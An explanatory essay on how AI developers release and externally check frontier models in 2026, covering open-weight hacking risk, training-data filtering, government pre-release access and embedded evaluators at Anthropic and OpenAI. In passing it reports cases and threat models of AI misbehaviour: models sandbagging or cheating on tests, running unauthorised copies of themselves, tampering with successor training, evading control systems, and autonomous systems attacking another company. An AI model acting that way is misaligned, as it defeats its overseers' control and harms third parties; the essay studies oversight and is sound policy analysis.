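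Epoch AI ran one experiment on the web browser Firefox. When programmers repair a security flaw in Firefox, the repair can become public before users receive the updated browser. An attacker can study the repair, work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the update yet. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In one attack that Lambert describes, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the user's computer.

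This is better evidence than most of what Kapoor and colleagues had to review, but it measures what the model can do, not how much it adds to what attackers could do without it, which is the marginal risk. Skilled attackers could already work backwards from a published fix. To measure what GLM-5.3 adds, we would need to know how long the same work takes them without it, and whether a closed model's safeguards would have stopped them from using that model instead. The people who ran the experiment were also experts, and an amateur might not get as far and would still have to lure victims to the page.

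The effects of GLM-5.3's release are harder to interpret. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine, though with more attacks, even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April.

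In October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that some people called the month "Black October". Reports of hacking also increased. At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view, but he said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He cites no evidence tracing the October attacks to an open model. The disclosures are ambiguous too, since attackers can no longer use a flaw that defenders have found and repaired.

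The lack of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions about GLM-5.3. It is weaker evidence for Lambert's claim that a release in April would have been fine. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and may have repaired many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. If so, the delay partly explains the calm after the release. Supporters of openness and of secrecy can both cite the same two months, and deciding between them would require a count of the flaws defenders repaired in that time.

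### Moonshot removes the attack material

Developers can also change what a model learns before they release it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 percent. The company published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

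Without the precaution, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. Removing the material prevented 9.5 points of that increase, or about a sixth. A large part of hacking is ordinary programming and patient problem-solving, and Moonshot couldn't remove those without ruining the product. Compared with an unfiltered K3.1 Pro, the released model is somewhat safer. Compared with the open model that people already had from Moonshot, it is a much better hacker, and the second comparison is closer to what marginal risk means. (Attackers could also choose GLM-5.3, so the increase over everything available is smaller.)

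This kind of filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject and were hard to teach it, even with up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question. A safeguard that only trains a model to refuse is usually much easier to undo once people have the weights.

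The precaution doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much. A month after the release, K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index that Raschka used. That makes it easier to ask other developers to take the same precaution. It also weakens the argument that a company must either publish a model with all its dangerous capabilities or keep the weights private.

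## Checking models before release and checking closed developers, 2020–2026

Without testing, nobody would have known how little Moonshot's filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Testing supports both the claim that a developer should hold a model back until it knows what the model can do and the claim that outsiders have no good reason to trust a developer whose work they can't inspect. A developer can act on both by letting outsiders inspect its work before it releases the model. If it finishes its tests in secret and then lets nobody check them, the public has to take the results on trust.

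### What testing changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it had found in testing that the model was very good at hacking. Those organisations had a head start until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, but at the US government's request, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Outsiders did test the model, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a 9 July assessment of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deceive people, sabotage work or secretly pursue its own goals. But because the government requested the limit, the case is better evidence of who can delay a release than of what testing achieves.

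A check before release is also limited by the tests it uses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had tried could do, and METR (2026) reported in June that it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

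In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's own testers had access to the model for ten business days. That may be enough time to confirm an ability they already suspect, but it leaves little time to find unexpected ones. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

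### One model behind two products

By November Anthropic had a more lasting arrangement. It released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

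This is structured access with different conditions for different customers. With GPT-2's staged release, everyone eventually got the full model. Anthropic doesn't need to eventually give everyone the abilities it restricts, because most people have no use for them. The hazard argument explains the application process fairly well, since the process makes it harder for some paying customers to get what they want. It doesn't settle why the weights are private, because Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep them private even without the hazard.

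The arrangement has weaknesses. Anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards has the same model that Mythos customers use. Anthropic also decides who qualifies for Mythos, and a capable researcher working alone may find it harder to qualify than a large company does. As with GPT-3, the controls matter less once people can download a comparable model.

### Stronger evidence of danger than in 2019

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a test of two OpenAI models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can safely let an AI attack. This one imitated a company's network, and the institute had hardened it and hadn't deliberately planted a way in.

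Both models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's much smaller and weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and stop it, so success in every run doesn't mean the models would succeed against every company.

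The institute also turned off the models' safeguards. OpenAI's customers get the models with safeguards on, but people who had the weights could remove the safeguards. The test is therefore better evidence about the danger of publishing the weights than about the danger of selling access.

The argument that these weights are too dangerous to release is much stronger than it was for GPT-2. GPT-2's fake news could do harm only if people believed it, but an attacker who controls a company's network doesn't need to persuade anyone. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of what the newer models add, though a full estimate of marginal risk would require the cost and success rate of skilled human attackers on the same network.

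That is not a reason to keep test results private too. The institute published the outcome, the cost and its own mistake. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, so customers had the model before the result was public.

### What a service reveals and what it hides

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, a developer could report how often a system fails a particular test, rather than just saying that it takes safety seriously. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and records that let an auditor trace how a developer built a system. An auditor can examine confidential material and publish only the conclusions, so a company can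 let outsiders check its claims without making that material public.

Anyone with access to an AI service can already learn a lot about its model. One dangerous answer is enough to prove that the model can give one, but it is much harder to prove that it never will. If a model goes badly wrong in one task out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it fails about 100 times a day, so the developer's records are a much better place to look for such failures.

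Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and retrain it to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see related material, such as the model's training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. They suggested that auditors could work on secure premises and under legal agreements to reduce the risk of leaks.

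Access to a model's written reasoning is a useful step beyond black-box testing, because a tester who sees only final answers could mistake a deliberately poor performance for a lack of ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that it also caught many cases of cheating. METR became more confident in this conclusion after OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

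But the company under review gave those checklist answers itself. If a developer answers falsely, an outside tester may have no way to find out, which is one reason to put inspectors inside the company.

### Models at work before the public knows of them

Testing a model just before release also misses what the developer has already done with it. The internal models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 were working on major problems before the public knew what they could do. A developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor.

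Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise at this stage. A model that works against its developers might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of the next model. The danger depends on both the model and the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use AI. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check those procedures.

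Apollo and others cite a case that became public in summer 2026, in which OpenAI's own autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test, so testing that version couldn't have caught it. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR took part in the investigation and read thousands of logs.

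Outside checks of internal models had begun a few months before. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The check wasn't tied to any product launch. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR said it had left out nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

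Inspectors can find practical faults this way. METR reports that in another exercise, one of its staff members spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Publishing Claude's weights wouldn't have exposed them, because the faults were in the company's systems, not the model.

### METR inside Anthropic

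In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had started work. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

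Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. IT之家 reports that METR takes no payment for the work and no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

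These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic chose to redact nothing.

The larger test came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure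 was 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the race argument again, applied to evidence about how fast the race is going. METR could list what it had and hadn't been able to discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

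Anthropic had announced narrow categories for redaction in October, but METR writes that for this assessment the company could redact any non-public information. The work began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, the categories are much broader than the announcement suggested.

The assessment did find something that outsiders couldn't have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but it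 left out how close the estimate was to twofold.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it couldn't work because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such close personal ties would generally have to step aside from an audit.

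Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send the team away.

So far, though, METR's findings don't look like those of an inspector that serves the company it inspects. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and then reviewed the changes the company planned to make. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold. These conclusions are awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But they don't show what would happen if METR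 concluded that Anthropic should stop, since METR can't force it to.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models try to defeat the systems meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice.
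- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

OpenAI and each group agree on the scope. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

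The rules about what employees tell evaluators are stricter still. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The confirmation rule protects the public from office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

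Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

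Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. He is least impressed by Goodfire's part, which he compares to contract work because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce for redactions, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce also can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public may therefore learn least about these internal models, which it has no other way of learning about.

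### The US government's early access

The American government can force a company to withdraw a model, which no invited inspector can do. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it doesn't create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Lawfare analysis of these events and the limit on GPT-5.6 calls the result a licensing system in practice.

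Outsiders can't easily judge whether those 19 days made anyone safer. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government may have good reasons to hide the details of a test for dangerous abilities, but it is harder to see why it should hide the rules, such as who does the testing and what counts as a failure. Secret rules prevent a company from showing that it was treated unfairly and the public from knowing whether it was treated leniently.

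| Arrangement | Who decides what checkers see | Who can redact | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which grants about the same tools as its own risk teams have | Anthropic, but METR can say that it did | METR's conclusions and some of the evidence |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, which agrees a scope with each group | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Separate reports, with limits on internal models and staff interviews |
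| US government | Unclear | Unclear | Little about how the framework operates |

The UK institute's December test shows that a government body can be more open than this without publishing anyone's weights.

### Whether inspection can replace publication

Inspectors can see things that developers usually don't publish. A developer could release its weights, code and data without disclosing how its staff use unreleased models. A few people with access to a company's records may learn more about its conduct than thousands of people with a copy of its model.

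METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A third opinion would be most valuable in such cases, but readers of METR's report can check its reasoning only where Anthropic did not redact the evidence. Hibbard argued for publishing designs because many readers find more errors than a few, and his argument also applies to an inspector's reasoning.

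Sharing the evidence with a few more people would help without giving it to rivals. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. The company declined because the redacted parts could speed up other developers. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted this as a case against publishing those parts but not as a reason to refuse his committee a confidential copy, which he requested by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason would justify that refusal only if the company doubted that the committee could keep the copy secret.

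Even a full copy for Parliament wouldn't let independent scientists repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team can't rerun METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data, and the models and computing behind it will have changed by the time anyone else is invited.

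The same problem affects research on models that anyone can pay to use. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent. They could compare the two versions because OpenAI still offered both. Once a company withdraws an old version, nobody outside the company can check earlier findings about it, whereas scientists who have downloaded a model's weights can keep testing it.
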